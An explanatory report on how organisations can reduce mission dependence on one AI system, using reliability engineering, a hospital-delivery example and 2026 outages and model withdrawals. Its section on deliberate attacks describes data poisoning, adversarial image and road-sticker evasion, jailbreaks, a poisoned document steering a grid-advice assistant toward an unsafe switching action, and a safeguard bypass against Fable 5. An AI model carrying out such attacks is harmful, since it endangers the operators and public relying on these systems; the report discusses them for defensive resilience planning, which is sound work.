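# Reducing how much a mission depends on a single AI system

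## What does it mean for an AI system to be critical to a mission?

Reducing dependence on an AI system means arranging an organisation's work so that it can still produce its main result when the AI goes wrong or is unavailable. The idea comes from reliability engineering, the study of how machines fail and with what consequences. Long before today's AI, designers of aircraft and weapons assumed that parts would break and considered what else would fail as a result.

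Organisations that use AI now face the same question, because many have moved it into work that they are obliged to keep running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey of British financial firms in which about three quarters were already using AI. Most of the uses involved some automated decision-making, though few were fully autonomous. Such a firm can look for a more reliable AI system. It can also organise its work so that an AI failure does little harm to the result, but to do that it needs to know how much the result depends on the AI.

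### Mission, component and criticality

In an invented example, a service delivers blood and urgent medicines to hospitals. Hospitals send in requests, one AI system decides the order and routes of the deliveries, and the drivers follow its plan. Some deliveries can wait a day, such as blood for a hospital that is only topping up its store, but others cannot wait at all.

A *mission* is the result an organisation exists to deliver, stated specifically enough to check whether it did. "Every urgent delivery arrives in time" qualifies because a clerk can compare the day's requests with the day's arrivals, while "supporting hospitals" is too vague to check. A *failed day* is one on which the service misses urgent deliveries. A *component* is any part of the arrangement that can fail by itself, such as the AI system, a van, a refrigerator at the depot or the telephone line.

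A component's *criticality* is how likely its failure is to harm the mission, and how badly. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), contractors were to list every way each part of a weapon system could fail, trace the effect of each failure on the whole system and the mission, and rank the failures. The procedure did not apply to software, but computer security adopted the approach decades later. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) traces its method back to this procedure and justifies ranking on the grounds that no organisation has the resources to protect everything equally.

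"Criticality" still has several meanings. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists four definitions. One concerns how serious the effects of a system's incorrect behaviour are, and another concerns how far an organisation depends on a system for the success of a mission. The 1980 military definition differs from both because it combines the consequences of a failure with its frequency, so a part that almost never breaks can rank low even if its loss would end the mission. For an organisation that uses AI, dependence is the more useful meaning because it distinguishes how often a system fails from what happens to the organisation when it does, and the organisation can act on each separately.

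A component whose failure alone stops the mission is a *single point of failure*. Electropedia's entry for *single-point failure* (2015), from the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, gives nearly the same definition. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) gives a standard example, an airliner with two engines. Neither engine is a single point of failure, because the aircraft can fly and land on the other one in the situations its operators expect. The Department of Defense added a condition that matters a good deal for AI: a part is not a single failure point if redundancy (a spare) or an alternative operating procedure makes up for its loss. The alternative procedure may be no more than a dispatcher with a road map, a telephone and enough practice.

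That dispatcher is a *fallback*, another way of doing the AI system's work when the system is unavailable or the organisation no longer trusts it. Few fallbacks match the AI system's full output. A dispatcher working by hand probably cannot plan every delivery of the day, but may well manage the urgent ones. If the service has decided beforehand that the other deliveries will wait, it has a *degraded mode*, a planned way of running in which the organisation continues the essential part of the mission and drops the rest.

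Shelby calls an AI system "degradable" if the service can fall back to a reduced path without it, and "irreducible" if nothing can replace the system and the service fails without it. Shelby treats this scale as separate from criticality. In this report, criticality includes it, because a component is less critical if the organisation can replace it within the hour.

A mission usually doesn't fail as soon as one component breaks. CERT/CC's *Mission Impact*, a scale that security teams use to judge software flaws, has four grades. In the first, only non-essential functions suffer. In the second, activities that support essential functions break down, but the functions themselves continue for a time. In the third, one essential function fails for longer than is acceptable, though the organisation can still accomplish its overall mission for a while. In the fourth, several or all essential functions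 fail, and the mission fails too. The hospital service can fail in similar stages. The planner stops, routine deliveries run late, the dispatcher falls behind, and eventually a hospital doesn't get the blood it needed by noon.

### When the work stops and when people are hurt

A system is *mission-critical* if the work stops without it. The US Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Function/Component Risk Assessment* applies the term to functions that, if corrupted or disabled, would probably cause mission failure or degradation. US federal agencies also use the term more narrowly. NIST's *mission critical* definition covers national security systems and systems handling information whose loss or misuse would cripple an agency's mission. A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can hurt people. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Safety-critical systems* says such a system must never harm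 people or its surroundings, whether or not it conforms to its specification. Its examples include the control systems of aircraft and chemical plants.

A system can be mission-critical without being safety-critical, and vice versa. If the software that lays out a daily newspaper crashes in the evening, no paper appears in the morning, but nobody is injured. A warehouse robot may have a sensor that stops it when someone steps in front of it. If that sensor breaks, the robot can still move goods, but it may crush someone's foot.

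Official severity scales often mix harm to people with failure of the mission. In the Department of Defense's ranking, a "catastrophic" failure may cause death or the loss of the weapon system, and a "critical" one may cause severe injury or damage that ends the mission. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) separates the two. Swanson, then the US Army official responsible for data and software, describes the risk from AI as the risk of failing to achieve an objective, and adds that an army has to tolerate some potential for injury in any case.

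The distinction is less clear for the hospital service. Its AI system has no physical contact with patients, but a patient could die if blood arrives late. Because the failed mission causes the harm in this case, measures that protect the mission also protect the patient. This is not true of every kind of harm an AI system can cause.

### Three factors of expected damage

The damage that an organisation should expect from failures of its AI system is a product of three quantities:

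*expected damage per year = AI failures per year × chance that a failure becomes a mission failure × cost of one mission failure*

Better models reduce the number of failures, and lower criticality reduces the chance that a failure becomes a mission failure. Suppose the hospital service's planner stops at dawn. The day may still succeed if the planner is running again before the first van leaves, if there are no urgent requests that morning, or if the dispatcher plans the urgent deliveries by hand. Only the last is under the service's control, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the AI. The harm from a mission failure is harder to reduce because it depends mostly on the mission itself. A patient without blood is in the same danger whether the planner, the van or the refrigerator failed.

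Expected damage is proportional to both the number of AI failures and the chance that each one makes the mission fail, so halving either has the same effect. Each improvement therefore reduces the benefit of the other. A fallback prevents a lot of expected damage if the AI fails every week, but little if it fails once in ten years, unless a mission failure would be enormously harmful.

The formula treats all failures alike, but a five-minute failure hardly ever affects the mission, while a five-week failure almost always does. A careful estimate therefore calculates the product separately for each kind of failure and adds the results. For this purpose, the most important way to divide failures is by how the organisation finds out about them.

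### Outage, withdrawal and silent failure

An *outage* is a failure in which the AI system visibly stops working. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had outages at nearly the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI applied a fix about 34 minutes later, but more errors followed. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem whose effects ended by 9:16 a.m. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.

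Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when two or more components fail for the same reason. Public information has not confirmed that this outage was one.

*Withdrawal* is the loss of a working AI system because its supplier, a government or the user decides to stop its use. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic would disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them on national security grounds. Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5 amid a supply-chain dispute over Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos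 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The Pentagon, itself a user, barred Anthropic from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). A more reliable model would not have prevented these losses, because none of them began with a technical fault.

In a *silent failure*, the AI system keeps running but gives wrong output that nobody has noticed. Shelby describes a model that scores loan applications at a firm gradually taking on a new type of customer. Every score arrives on time and in the right format, and every availability monitor shows green, but the decisions get steadily worse. If the firm counts only hours of downtime, it will record no failure.

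Two episodes at Anthropic suggest how long such a condition can last even when people are looking. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Users complained from early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. In spring 2026, users of its programming tool Claude Code complained for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three unrelated product changes. Each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported different symptoms. In both cases, the users who noticed were reading the output and judging it. Drivers who follow a route plan without reading it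 critically would probably have taken longer to notice a problem.

A fallback works for outages and withdrawals because people notice both. When the screen goes blank or the supplier sends a notice, the dispatcher starts planning by hand from the map. A withdrawal may last much longer than an outage, and a dispatcher who can plan by hand for a morning may not be able to do it for three months. The same fallback doesn't help with a silent failure, because nobody knows to use it. If the AI planner is working from an outdated list of closed roads, it still produces a complete plan, the vans set out, and the service learns of the error when a hospital telephones to ask where its blood is. By then the day's deliveries have failed, even though a capable dispatcher was available.

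The fallback still needs something to trigger it. An *independent check* is a test of the AI system's output that does not share the system's data, model or reasoning. Swanson gives an everyday example. A navigation app once led Swanson to the car park of a primary school instead of a company's office, which did no harm. Before taking an important guest to dinner, however, one might check the restaurant's opening hours on its own website or by phone. Phoning is the better check, because if the app had copied its hours from the website, the website would contain the same mistake.

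The Department of Defense recognized the same difficulty in hardware. Its analysts normally assumed that one part failed at a time, but when the operator could not detect a failure, they had to work out what would happen if a second part failed too.

### Criticality and authority

How much a mission needs an AI system is different from the system's *authority*, which is what it is able and permitted to do without anyone else's consent.

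How critical an AI system is to a mission is a separate question from how much authority it has. Suppose the hospital service also uses an AI assistant for office correspondence, with access to every mailbox, the hospitals' records and the account that pays suppliers. The assistant could send confidential records to a stranger or pay a forged invoice, but the service could switch it off today without delaying any deliveries. The route planner, by contrast, might only propose plans, which a dispatcher must approve before any van moves. This approval step reduces the planner's authority, but the mission still depends on the planner if nobody knows how to draw up a plan by hand, because the dispatcher would have nothing to approve if it stopped working.

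*SoK*, a survey of the security risks of AI in services such as electricity and water (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists limiting an AI system's authority and having fallback procedures as separate requirements. To limit authority, it proposes "bounded deployment", in which the operator restricts what the system may do, what it can connect to and how far the consequences of an error can spread. The operator does this through measures such as narrow permissions, human approval of actions and a way to undo them.

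They also give an example of how formal authority can be misleading. An AI assistant advises the operators of an electricity grid but cannot throw a switch. An attacker corrupts one of the documents it draws on, and it recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts the advice. The assistant had no formal authority over the grid, but in practice its recommendation determined what the operator did.

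Lowering criticality therefore does not limit the harm that an AI system does directly. Even an excellent fallback for planning the service's routes would not recall the confidential records or recover the money. Low criticality does let an organisation switch the system off as soon as someone suspects a problem, without having to weigh that suspicion against serious damage to its mission.

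## Why limit dependence instead of only making the AI more reliable?

Four arguments count against only making the AI more reliable. They concern the failure rates that critical systems have to meet, deliberate attacks, accidents in tightly linked systems, and the withdrawal of working systems. Better models have weakened the argument about failure rates since 2020, while events in 2026 have made the argument about withdrawal much stronger. Reliability can still look like the better option, because fewer AI failures reduce expected damage just as well as lower criticality does, and a better model also does better work when nothing goes wrong, which a fallback does not.

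### How reliable critical systems have to be

Engineers who certify aircraft, cars and industrial equipment sort each function by how dangerous its failure would be. Many of their standards attach a rough failure rate to each level of danger. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared those rates with the best AI results of the time.

| Field | Loosest level with a stated rate | Strictest level |
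|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 10⁻³ failures an hour (one in about six weeks) | 10⁻⁹ an hour (one in about 114,000 years) |
| Cars | 10⁻⁶ an hour (one in about 114 years) | 10⁻⁸ an hour (one in about 11,400 years) |
| General industrial equipment | 10⁻⁵ an hour (one in about 11 years) | 10⁻⁸ an hour (one in about 11,400 years) |

Safety levels for cars range from the strictest, which covers an airbag that goes off by accident, to the loosest, which covers the failure of the rear lights on both sides.

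In 2020, naming the object in a photograph was one of AI's most celebrated successes. The best programs' first guess was right a little under 90 per cent of the time, and one of their first five guesses was right well over 90 per cent of the time. Even with five guesses, they failed more than once in 100 uses. A program that judges ten images a second from a vehicle's camera judges 36,000 an hour. To fail only once in 1,000 hours, the loosest rate in aviation, it could misjudge only one image in 36 million, an accuracy of 99.999997 per cent.

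The hourly rates are only a guide. According to the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, historical data cannot supply the failure probability of a single software function. The rates also apply to a whole function, not to each of its parts. Under the car standard, two properly independent parts built to the second-loosest level can together meet the strictest one. Designers in these industries have long accepted imperfect parts, as long as the function does not depend on any one of them. Lohn recommends the same approach to AI, with systems that stay resilient even though their AI components fail often.

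A test score also depends on the conditions of the test. Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways and at ten strengths, then gave them to five image classifiers. Accuracy fell gradually rather than collapsing, so the classifiers were less brittle than their reputation. But many small spots, like falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch that hid the same share of the picture. A speech recognition program of the period got 3.1 per cent of words wrong on one set of clear recordings, against 5.0 per cent for people. With real background noise, the program got 21.6 per cent wrong and people 11.8 per cent. Similarly, a hospital service that has tested its route planner only on ordinary weekdays does not yet know how well the planner works in heavy snow.

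Today's models are far better than those classifiers, but a model that scores well on single tasks can still fail often in longer work. If a job has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it will complete the whole job without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time.

One can object that the comparison with safety standards is unfair. Models now outperform people on many tasks, and nobody expects a dispatcher to work for 114 years without a mistake. If the AI system replaces someone who made more errors, the mission should be safer. Lohn accepts part of this objection, noting that image classifiers already outperformed people in 2020 and that a limit of one error in a million may be too strict for them.

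But critical systems have had a century to adapt to fallible people. An organisation that replaces a dispatcher with a more accurate planner and drops the supervisor who checked the dispatcher's work may end up with a weaker system. Lohn also points out that human operators differ, which gives some protection against all of them failing in the same way. Ten dispatchers will probably misread different addresses, but if the planner misreads a new style of address, it will misread every address in that style at every depot that uses the planner.

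The objection is therefore a good reason to use the AI system, but not to depend on it alone. However, if models come to fail as rarely as certified aircraft systems do, the argument from failure rates will become much weaker, and the case for lower dependence will rest on the other three arguments.

### Deliberate attacks

Test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave when someone is trying to make it fail. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes *data poisoning*, a common attack in which someone alters the data a model learns from. Lohn imagines a supply system that predicts next month's orders from past ones. An attacker plants a false pattern in its records so that they can later halve a month's delivery of tank oil to Syria by sending a large shipment of screws to Kazakhstan the month before.

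In an *evasion attack*, attackers alter the model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. Lohn changed a photograph of a university building so slightly that people would have trouble noticing. A standard image program had classified the original as a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence, but classified the altered version as a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. In a 2019 demonstration by the Chinese company Tencent, a small sticker on the road made a Tesla swerve.

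Developers can often patch a known flaw in ordinary software. The weaknesses that attackers exploit in an AI model are harder to remove because they come from imperfections in what the model has learned, and even a well-trained model has a seemingly endless number of these. Attackers also may not need access to the victim's computers. For example, they can attack a car's AI system by putting a sticker on the road.

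Lohn's main example of a defence is a car approaching a stop sign. Attackers have altered the sign so that the car's vision system reads it as a 45 mph speed limit. The car may stop anyway, because its radar or laser detects crossing traffic or because it is programmed never to cross a blind junction at high speed. A human driver may also notice and brake. The attack has fooled the classifier, but any one of these separate safeguards can still stop the car. Lohn concludes that robustness is more likely to come from combining safeguards in this way than from models that nobody can fool.

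Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no supplier can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks differ from a sticker on the road, but in both cases an attacker chooses the input.

Better defences can also make the model less useful by stopping harmless requests. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the company trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks that technique over 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

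Most organisations, however, may have few enemies who would go to this trouble. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. Lohn points out in the paper on brittleness that any car enthusiast can drain the brake fluid from someone else's car, yet nobody calls cars brittle, because the law deters most people from doing this.

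The incident count is five years old and covers only reported incidents, so it is weak evidence about attacks today. It does suggest that the argument is strongest where someone gains from the failure, as in war or fraud. Even there, extra safeguards don't make an organisation immune. Lohn warns that attackers can compromise several systems or look for the one part that all the systems depend on.

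### Accidents in tightly linked systems

Some accidents happen without an attacker or a clearly broken part. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, attributes them to a combination of two properties of a system. Its interactions are *complex* if its parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't readily follow. Its parts are *tightly coupled* if a change in one quickly forces changes in others, with little slack. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which several small events combine, and that the operators will not understand it while it is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

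The hospital service could fail without any fault in its planner. Suppose a hospital's computer receives no reply to an urgent request and sends it again. The planner treats the copy as a second request and loads the same order of blood onto two vans. The stock program then records that the depot has run out, so the planner postpones another hospital's request until new supplies arrive. Each program has followed its rules. The plan was correct for the data the planner had, so a more accurate planner would have produced the same one.

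Engineers met surprises of this kind before modern AI. Williams and Yampolskiy describe controllers from the 1970s and 1980s that adjusted themselves to the machine they were running. Such a controller could work steadily for a long time, suddenly start to swing back and forth, and then settle down. During the calm periods, its input varied too little to keep its estimates of the machine accurate, so they drifted. The swings supplied the missing information and corrected the estimates. Simpler controllers did not behave like this, and designers could not predict it because it appeared only when the controller was running the real machine.

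A second group of researchers objected that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run complex and hazardous operations for long periods without a major accident. The organisational theorist Karl Weick listed traits that these *high-reliability organisations* share, including redundancy, constant training (often in simulators) and a culture in which people watch for early signs of trouble. They also seem to avoid a dilemma in Perrow's theory, which is that central control keeps a system simpler but couples it more tightly, while local control does the reverse. These organisations let the people closest to a problem decide what to do, but give everyone the same goals and training.

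The two theories partly describe different periods in an organisation's life, a reconciliation Williams and Yampolskiy take from Shrivastava and colleagues. A good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually depart from the written procedure because shortcuts save time. This does little harm while the parts of the system can run fairly independently. But when an emergency requires everyone to work closely together again, they find they no longer can. The hospital service might have a sound written procedure for planning by hand, but after two quiet years the dispatchers may have stopped practising it and the road maps may be out of date.

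Williams and Yampolskiy apply both theories to AI by rating the system around the model as well as the model itself. An assessor scores coupling and complexity from 1 to 5 and estimates whether people could step in before an error does harm. That depends on how quickly the AI's output takes effect, how easily people can observe the system and how much attention they give it. In automated share trading, people may not have time to step in, because the system can go from apparently normal to disastrous before anyone realises something is wrong.

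The remaining factor is *correctability*, which is close to the opposite of criticality. It is high if operators can turn the AI off without disrupting the system or if a backup can take over quickly, and low if the system needs the AI to keep running and has no alternative. In their example of a nuclear plant's cooling control, the same failure does different amounts of damage depending on which safeguards work. If the backup cooling works, the plant loses a day's production. If the backup fails as well, the plant may lose the reactor core, and if the containment also fails, the accident may harm millions of people.

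These ratings organise an assessor's judgement, but Williams and Yampolskiy do not show that the ratings predict accidents. They acknowledge that the difference between simple and complex interactions is partly subjective, because a process that baffles a beginner may look straightforward to an experienced operator.

Perrow's theory is also an argument against fallbacks and checks, because they add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. This is a good reason to keep safeguards simple. A dispatcher with a map and a list of urgent requests adds fewer new interactions than a program that compares two planners and automatically switches between them.

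Shrivastava and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that an accident that is inevitable in principle has no practical importance if it would take far longer to happen than the system will be in use. The hospital service therefore can't use the theory to decide how much to spend on a fallback. But the theory is a reason to doubt that a list of known faults covers everything that could go wrong, even if each fault has been carefully fixed.

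### When a working system disappears

Better engineering can, in principle, weaken each of these three arguments, but it does much less to protect against withdrawal. Two withdrawals in 2026 involved Anthropic, but they differed in who acted and how long users had to prepare.

In the earlier case, the user ended the arrangement. The US military began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026.

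The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). But the same post gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. PBS reported that the technology was already embedded in military platforms.

The amount of notice each user got roughly matched how much it depended on Claude. FedScoop reported at the time that, among other civilian uses, the Department of Commerce produced analytical reports and charts with Claude, and a national laboratory was testing it for programming. Staff can do such work more slowly by other means, so an immediate stop was at least feasible. The military could not stop overnight without disrupting its operations, even though the president had just declared that it didn't need Claude.

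On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 180 days ended on 2 September, and about a week later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that roughly 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes Michael as saying that the work on Maven, a military data platform from Palantir, had moved months before.

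The BBC's sources described a less orderly removal. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries the BBC's story, reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. According to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, several sources told the BBC that the military had kept using it until early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official said that such tools were not "plug and play" and that removing them was painful. By either account, full removal took about seven months from the president's order and missed the Pentagon's own deadline.

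The legal position also kept changing. After a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government in March, the government allowed its employees and contractors to use Claude again (China Daily, *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon*, 2026). The same judge made a permanent order in August but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, two to one. An agency planning its work around Claude could hardly have predicted from one month to the next whether it would be allowed to use the model.

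The replacement may have gone well all the same. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reports that Palantir's technology chief denied any disruption to operations. Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Both men have an interest in describing it as a success, since Palantir sells the platform and Michael was responsible for the migration. If they are right, several months' notice and a choice of other suppliers were enough to replace even a deeply embedded model. But Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier's model might fall behind its rivals.

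Anthropic's customers had much less warning in June, a few hours at best. The company had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group of security partners. On 12 June the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A written order followed at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

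The order required a government licence before any foreign national could have access to the models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Some accounts, including Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*, wrongly describe it as a ban on access for every customer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone from both models, including American companies with only American staff, which the order was not directed at. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

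Buyers and sellers of AI soon cited the episode. Dunham quotes Michael Pelosi, a manager at the Canadian AI company Cohere, who argues that an organisation should have sole control of the "off switch". Cohere competes with Anthropic, so Pelosi benefits if customers agree. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes a more detached observer, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington. He expects users to conclude that the government could also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google.

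The suspension is better evidence of how fast a withdrawal can happen than of how much harm it does. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone can have reorganised essential work around it, and Anthropic's older models remained available. The known complaints are modest. In Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*, a researcher said the model had sped up her work for a day and a half before she lost access. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued the government. The same order would probably have done much more harm if hospitals or banks had been using the model for two years.

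A second supplier may be enough to deal with a ban on one company, without reducing dependence on AI. But the near-simultaneous outages of September 2026 are a reason not to assume that rival services always fail separately. Either way, the organisation has to arrange the alternative before it needs it. The same is true if the organisation itself wants to stop using an AI system. Without another way to plan urgent deliveries, the hospital service would have to keep using a planner it no longer trusts.

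### Zillow's price forecasts

People notice when an AI system is withdrawn, but its errors can go unnoticed for months. The American property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars through such errors. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses from their owners, made small repairs and resold them. To decide what to pay, the company used a computer model to forecast what each house would sell for several months later. The mission was to resell houses at a profit, and every purchase depended on the forecast.

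When a price forecast is too high, the purchase goes through as usual, and the company learns of its mistake only when it tries to sell the house. By then it may have made the same mistake on thousands of others. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought about 9,700 houses and sold about 3,000, so it was buying houses much faster than it could find out whether its forecasts were right. In October it stopped making new offers for the rest of the year and blamed a shortage of workers and supplies for renovations.

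Two weeks later, on 2 November, Zillow announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its results for the quarter included a $304 million write-down on houses it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million in losses on houses in the next quarter. In all of 2021, the home-buying segment lost $881 million. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. Its forecasts had been wrong in both directions, and Barton did not think adjusting the model would solve the problem.

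How much of the loss the model caused is disputed. Employees told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that managers had feared buying too few houses and had pushed offers above the values that the model and the company's own analysts had reached. If so, the model's errors were only part of the cause, and people made them worse. Opendoor, a competitor, also priced houses with algorithms and bought more of them than Zillow in the same quarter, but it had no write-down on that scale. The model could still have caused some of the loss, since a business that adds a margin to a poor forecast loses money on both the margin and the forecast error. But the employees' account and Opendoor's results make it doubtful that a somewhat better model would have saved Zillow Offers.

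Buying more slowly would have limited the damage under either explanation, because sales would have exposed the errors while Zillow still owned few houses. The company survived. It earned most of its profit by selling advertising to estate agents, which didn't require predicting what a house would sell for in six months.

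## How can an organisation measure how much it depends on one AI system?

On 25 February 2026, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess their reliance on Claude, as Axios reported in *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic* (2026). Two days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Counting the employees who use Claude or adding up its bills wouldn't show a company what would happen to its work without the model. Hundreds of people may use it to tidy their emails, while a single engineer uses it for a step that every delivery depends on. Scales that rate how freely an AI system may act don't help much either, because they measure the system's authority rather than the organisation's dependence on it.

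A better measure estimates how often AI failures will cause the mission to fail. Engineers have a method for this kind of estimate that dates back to the Apollo programme of the 1960s, as Kujawski and Miller recount in *The Mission Dependency Index* (2009).

### Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis

The method is *failure mode, effects and criticality analysis*, or FMECA, and the Department of Defense set out its best-known version in the 1980 procedure. Besides tracing the effects of each way a part can fail, or *failure mode*, the analyst records how an operator would notice it. To rank the failure modes, the analyst then gives each one a criticality number:

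*C = β × α × λ × t*

Here λ is how often the part fails and t is how long it operates, so λ × t is the expected number of failures. α is the share of those failures that occur in the failure mode being assessed, and β is the chance that such a failure makes the mission fail. C is the expected number of mission failures from that mode. The formula resembles the one for expected damage, but it leaves out how much damage a mission failure does and is calculated separately for each kind of AI failure.

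In the procedure's example, a part fails 7.2 times in a million hours. Two of its failure modes can cause a critical loss. They account for 30 and 20 per cent of the failures, and β is 0.5 for both. The analyst therefore expects 1.08 critical losses from the first and 0.72 from the second, or 1.8 in total, in a million hours. The other half of the failures have only minor effects, and the analyst counts them separately.

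The same calculation works for the hospital service. Suppose its route planner fails ten times a year. Four are outages, which have a β of 0.8 because the planner sometimes recovers before the vans leave or there are no urgent requests that morning. The other six are silent failures, which have a β of 0.5 because about half of the wrong plans delay only deliveries that could have waited. These figures, like all the others for the service, are illustrative.

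| Arrangement | Failed days from outages | Failed days from silent failures | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 10 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 6.2 |
| With a manual fallback | 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| With the fallback and an independent check | 0.4 | 10 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 1.0 |

The fallback prevents nearly all the failed days caused by outages but none of those caused by silent failures, which account for 3.0 of the remaining 3.4 failed days. Buying a second, even better fallback would address only the other 0.4.

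The independent check reduces the β of silent failures to 0.1, but only because the fallback is already in place. If the check found a bad plan and nobody could draw up another, the silent failure would become an outage, which has a β of 0.8.

Dividing each total by the ten AI failures gives the average chance that a failure causes a failed day. This chance falls from 0.62 to 0.34 and then to 0.10, although the planner still fails ten times a year. To reach one failed day a year through reliability alone, the service would need a planner that failed only about 1.6 times a year.

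The calculation assumes that one AI failure ruins at most one day, so it can't handle a withdrawal of the system that lasts for weeks. It also assumes a constant failure rate, as the reliability software company ReliaSoft points out. This is reasonable for many electronic parts, but an AI system may suddenly start failing more often after its supplier updates it. The figure of ten failures a year is therefore an estimate for the present version only.

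If there are no failure rates, the Department of Defense lets analysts sort failure modes into five levels of likelihood, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", and plot them on a grid against severity. This is enough to decide which failure modes to look at first, but it can't show how many failed days a fallback would prevent.

### Birnbaum importance

FMECA's total combines how often the AI fails with how much each failure matters. *Birnbaum importance*, which the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, measures only how much a component's failure matters. It is the chance that the mission succeeds if the component works, minus the chance that it succeeds if the component fails.

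Suppose the hospital service's vans run on 99 per cent of days. Without a fallback, the service succeeds on 99 per cent of days when the planner works and on none when it fails, so the planner's importance is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. A manual fallback that works 90 per cent of the time leaves the first figure unchanged. But when the planner fails, the service can now succeed if the vans and the fallback both work, which happens 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1 per cent of the time. The planner's importance falls to 0.99 − 0.891 = 0.099, a tenth of what it was.

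Rausand's *Component Importance* shows that this number is also the probability that the system is in a state where whether it works depends on the component. For the planner, this is the probability that on a given day the vans run but the dispatcher's fallback would not work, which is again 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099.

This calculation doesn't use the planner's own reliability, so replacing the planner with a model that failed half as often would leave its importance unchanged. That makes Birnbaum importance a purer measure of dependence than the number of failed days. Reliability does matter when calculating how much a perfect planner would help. Rausand calculates the most that a perfect component could add to the mission's chance of success by multiplying the component's importance by its chance of failing. A fallback that cuts the planner's importance to a tenth therefore also cuts the gain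 from perfecting the planner to a tenth.

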